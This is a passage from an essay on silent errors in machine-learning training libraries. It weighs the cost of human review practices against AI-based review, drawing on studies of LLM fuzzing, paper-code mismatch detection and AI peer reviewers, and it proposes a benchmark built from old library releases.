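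Limozin and colleagues had better incentives than most. Their correction showed that the ordinary two-stage method beat its rivals, a new result that they put in their paper's title. If the repaired baseline had gained only half a point, the same work would have been much harder to publish. A student writing a thesis also has months to spend on a discrepancy that a maintainer might have to set aside after an afternoon. A grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provided the computing time.

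Companies employ many of the people who maintain these libraries. Hugging Face maintains TRL, and one of the developers credited on DeepSpeed's 2024 change used a Microsoft email address for it and a Snowflake address for a later fix. An employer has reason to pay for features and speed its own teams need, but less reason to pay for tests of settings it doesn't use. People who use CPU offloading are short of GPU memory, so they were probably among the least able to pay for tests of it.

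Review time is scarce even at rich companies. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spent about six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and that half of reviews took more than about a day to get every approval. Reviewing every change twice as carefully would slow all development, including repairs. Maintainers could instead reserve the extra care for code that computes losses, masks, rewards or gradients.

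### Which practices find most per hour

Nobody seems to have measured how many silent errors different kinds of review find per hour in training libraries. The next table therefore gives estimates based on judgement, assuming that one in 100 changes to loss or gradient code introduces a silent error.

| Practice | Assumed time and success | Hours per silent error caught |
|---|---|---|
| Test the diagnoses that users have already posted | 2 hours each; 1 in 20 is a real silent error | 40 |
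| Require a small worked example with each change | 1 hour; catches 60% | 170 |
| Reproduce a published result in a second library | 800 hours; finds two errors | 400 |
| Have someone who knows the code read each change | 2 hours; catches 30% | 670 |
| Have someone new to the code read each change | 30 minutes; catches 5% | 1,000 |
| Formally inspect each change | 8 person-hours; catches 60% | 1,300 |

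Only the two errors in the reproduction row are real. They come from Limozin and colleagues' study, and the 800 hours are a guess at the length of a thesis project. The row is probably also too favourable to reproduction, since people who rebuild a result and find nothing wrong seldom publish.

The known cases best support the top row. A maintainer with a few hours a month to test old reports could have ended both the loss-normalisation error and the dropped gradients much sooner. But someone must also have the authority to act on the result. ERROR recounts how researchers reported serious concerns about 172 clinical trials to journals in 2019. More than five years later, the journals had retracted only 22.

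The main evidence for worked examples is the DeepSpeed change, where adding up four numbers would have exposed the error. Worked examples work less well against errors that the person making a change hasn't imagined, such as the mean-of-means error.

The order also depends on how common silent errors are. If only one change in 1,000 introduces one, catching each error through worked examples would take about 1,700 hours, and the time per error would also rise tenfold for the other ways of checking individual changes. Reproducing published results might then be a better use of time, because one reproduction tests the combined effect of every change made to a library so far.

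## What review by AI systems adds

Human reviewers miss silent errors largely because they lack the time or the right mix of knowledge. Language models have some knowledge of both calculus and GPU programming, and maintainers can run them on every change. Whether this helps depends on how many real errors the models find and how many false reports people have to check. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured this for silent errors in deep-learning libraries, for mismatches between papers and their code, and for errors in published papers.

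### Finding new bugs from old ones

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Fuzzers are good at noticing crashes, but to notice a wrong number they need an oracle, a rule that says what the right answer is. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* presents a tool, TransFuzz, that takes its oracles from old bug reports, in which developers have already explained what should have happened. It works in five steps:

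1. A language model reads the report and repair of an old bug and extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the fault, and the oracle.
2. The tool ranks the library's other functions by how closely a description of what they do matches that of the faulty one.
3. For each of the ten closest matches, a model adapts the conditions and the oracle to the new function and writes a test program.
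4. The tool runs the tests. If one reports a bug, a model checks whether the symptoms match the original, whether a correct function could also fail the test, and whether the developers' reason for calling the original a bug applies here.
5. If the report passes, the tool tries more functions, starting with those most similar to the one that just failed. If no report passes, it stops.

The fourth step is necessary because similar functions can have different correct behavior. An old bug made PyTorch's multiplication give different results for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz applied the test for that bug to a function that computes remainders, and the test reported a bug. The function was correct, because 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3, so the check removed the report.

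*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports that its tool, TransFuzz, started from 7,466 old issues and found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch for $89 in language-model fees. About two in seven of the tool's reports were false. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common way to check for bugs, would have missed 30 of the 31. Twenty-three of the bugs had been in PyTorch for more than three years, which is good evidence that silent errors can survive very wide use. But seven of the 31 were wrong messages, four were wrong outputs and only one was a wrong gradient, so most of them probably never changed what a model learned.

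Li and colleagues followed their study of silent bugs in the PyTorch compiler with a similar tool, in which a language model alters existing tests to reproduce the conditions behind past bugs. It found 23 new silent errors. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. Five earlier testing tools had together caught only 34% of the known errors in a benchmark.

Bugs are easier to find in a compiler than in most code because the compiled program should do the same thing as the original. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a fuzzer that used this rule on LLVM, another compiler, and led to five repairs in a few weeks. Its author later spent over $10,000 in one afternoon running AI agents over LLVM's code, and they found hundreds of plausible bugs. Someone still has to confirm each one, which could occupy a small team for months.

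These results show that AI systems have found silent errors in PyTorch that nobody had found before. There seems to be no published case of an AI system doing so in TRL, verl or DeepSpeed, though a contributor who used one might not mention it.

### What counts as proof

Someone who reports a security flaw can show that it is real by attaching an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something it shouldn't be able to do. Crashes are similarly easy to demonstrate. Twelve of the bugs that TransFuzz found across three libraries received CVE numbers as security vulnerabilities, and 11 of those were crashes.

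A reviewer can't prove that training code is wrong without knowing what its developers intended. In one case, TransFuzz found that compiling an attention function changed its gradients. The report passed every automatic check, and PyTorch's developers first marked it high priority. After several rounds of discussion, they decided the difference was an acceptable result of the compiler's optimisations.

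Language models are poor at this judgement without guidance. When TransFuzz's developers simply asked a model whether each of a set of test results showed a real bug, 31% of the results it called bugs were real. Calling every result a bug would have been right 28% of the time. With the checks in the fourth step, the model's figure rose from 31% to 66%.

In training libraries, a reviewer can sometimes find the intended behaviour in the documentation. Hugging Face documented that gradient accumulation should give the same update as one large batch, so a model could have written a test for the loss-normalisation error from that sentence alone. The KL penalty error is harder to catch this way because the GRPO paper's pseudocode contains the same mistake as the code, so an AI reviewer that compared the two would have approved both.

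TransFuzz's method could be especially useful for errors that several libraries share. TransFuzz transferred silent bugs only within PyTorch, because correct behaviour differs too much between general-purpose frameworks. But the rule for gradient accumulation is the same in every training library, so after Hugging Face's repair, someone could have asked a model to write the test with 10 and 90 tokens for verl, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, which all kept the mistake for more than a year.

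### Comparing papers with their code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between papers and code from GitHub issues and reproduction studies. They gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked for a list of discrepancies. The two best models each found 43 of the 92. They also checked the additional discrepancies that three models had reported in 20 papers, and found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were real, compared with 86% of GPT-5's and 67% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model.

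The models had the most trouble with steps that were in the code but missing from the paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dude* that this is because models start from a paper's claims and look for each one in the code, which can't reveal a step the paper leaves out. Their system also starts from the code and checks it against the paper. The next table shows its results with GPT-5.4 on the same 92 mismatches, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

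| Method | Mismatches found | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 69 | 24 |
| The same, with negotiation and filtering (Dude) | 74 | 5 |

In the last version, the agents discuss what the paper claims before reporting a conflict, and discard code that is irrelevant to the paper's contribution. Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 papers from two recent machine-learning conferences. It reported 45 real discrepancies and three false ones, an average of more than two real discrepancies per peer-reviewed paper.

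Some mismatches between a paper and its code concern the evidence for a result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. The paper describes a manuscript that reported 1,000 random iterations of a test. An AI reviewer read the code and found that it instead ran 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region.

A tool like Dude might detect that a PPO trainer divides by answer length when the paper's formula doesn't. It would be much less likely to find DeepSpeed's dropped gradients, which came from a package outside the papers' own code. SciCoQA excludes ordinary bugs by definition, so its scores don't measure how well models find them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also found that models did worse as the input grew longer. Half of their code bases had fewer than about 39,000 tokens, far fewer than a training library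 and the packages it depends on.

### Errors in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. People checked 316 of these reports and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes might affect how readers understood the results. The system also found 60% of the errors that the team planted in other papers. If both rates hold for all 2,500 papers, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

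*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones. In a test on 29 real errors from mathematics and computer science papers that later needed a correction or retraction, the full system found 26, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16.

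In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning preprints, some as subtle as a changed sign on a minor term. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Detailed instructions raised these figures to 81% and 51%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93.

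| Study | Errors to find | Found by the best single system | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | 60% | 17% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real | 90% | Not given |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted | 81% | 13% |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |

The AI reviewers were less reliable on mathematics, which is where the loss and KL errors would fall, than their averages suggest. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran them on clean copies of the machine-learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' reports about mathematics were false, compared with 3% of their general criticisms. Authors reported a similar problem with the tool Google offered to people submitting to a large machine-learning conference. Of the 733 who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, but only 65% found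 its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak created by deleting information from a paper. The DeepSpeed error was also an omission, since the code never copied the sum back. A missing line may be harder for an AI reviewer to detect than a wrong one, although code review could differ from paper review.

### More code for the same reviewers

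AI systems also write some of the code that people have to review. With a coding agent, anyone can send an open-source project a proposed change within seconds. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* reports that the same small teams must review an unprecedented number of agent-written pull requests to Transformers, most of them incomplete or incorrect. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* now asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents and warns that maintainers will probably close such pull requests unread. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) says that some projects have stopped accepting outside contributions.

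These rules are understandable, but they could block the people who find silent errors. Limozin's repair to DeepSpeed was a first contribution. If a newcomer used an agent to write a similar repair for Transformers today, the maintainers might never read it. Hugging Face also found that the unwanted requests tend to cluster around real problems, so several poor repairs to the same function may mean the function needs attention.

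PyTorch (2026) is more open to large batches of agent-written repairs, because many bugs add up even though each is too small to justify days of a person's time. Its guidelines require the developers to agree beforehand that the repairs are worth the time to review. Agents could take over the old reports that bots now mark as stale, including correct diagnoses like Atry's.

### Whether models miss their own mistakes

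If one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, both may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers sometimes did. Evidence on whether this happens with AI models is limited. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted errors in machine-learning papers and found fewer of them than the GPT and Claude models did. But it also came last on astrophysics papers in which a Claude model had planted the errors, so it was probably just a weaker reviewer. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 wrote 543 artificial mismatches and was unusually good at finding them.

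However, planted errors differ from real mistakes because a model asked to break a formula starts with the correct one. A model that writes a mean of means because it has seen that pattern in thousands of training scripts will probably miss the same error during review. To measure this, researchers could collect mistakes that several models made unintentionally in loss and gradient code, then have every model review all of them.

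Until someone does, it makes sense to use a reviewer from a different company. Litvak found that the models' detections were only partly correlated, so combining them caught many more errors. Combining them would also produce more false reports.

### A test on old releases

The best test of AI review for training libraries would use old releases with silent errors that people have since found. *TTrace* similarly recreated known errors from old versions of NVIDIA's code, but did not use them to test an AI reviewer.

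Researchers could collect 40 such errors from DeepSpeed, Transformers, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, including some in masks, chat templates and reward code, where a mistake could affect safety training. For each error, the AI reviewer would get the faulty release and a repaired copy without being told which was which. It should also review the original change separately, since models do worse with long inputs.

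The model being tested must not have seen the fix. Researchers can easily remove internet access and the code's later history, but the model may remember the fix from its training data. Most models in SciCoQA did worst on the newest papers, which suggests that they had seen some of the older ones. Even a model trained before Limozin's repair might have read the 2024 comment that pointed out the DeepSpeed error. The test should therefore use errors that became public only after the model's training data ended. Researchers could also run today's models on today's releases, seal the reports, and compare them in two years with the errors people have found by then.

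Each report should include a small test with a known answer and a reason for expecting that answer. For DeepSpeed, a test that adds up four known gradients would be enough. A report would count as a success if its test failed on the faulty release and passed on the repaired one. Maintainers would judge the remaining reports without knowing which model had written them, because some might describe new errors and others might describe design choices.

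If a reviewer found 30 of the 40 errors, its detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The number of false reports would matter as much. Suppose again that one in 100 changes to gradient code introduces a silent error, and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of these errors but also flags 5% of the sound changes. In 1,000 changes, it would catch eight errors and raise about 50 false alarms. If a maintainer needed an hour to check each report, each error caught would take about seven hours of checking, much less than the estimates for human review. If the reviewer flagged 30% of sound changes, each error caught would take about 38 hours, roughly the same as testing the diagnoses that users have already posted.
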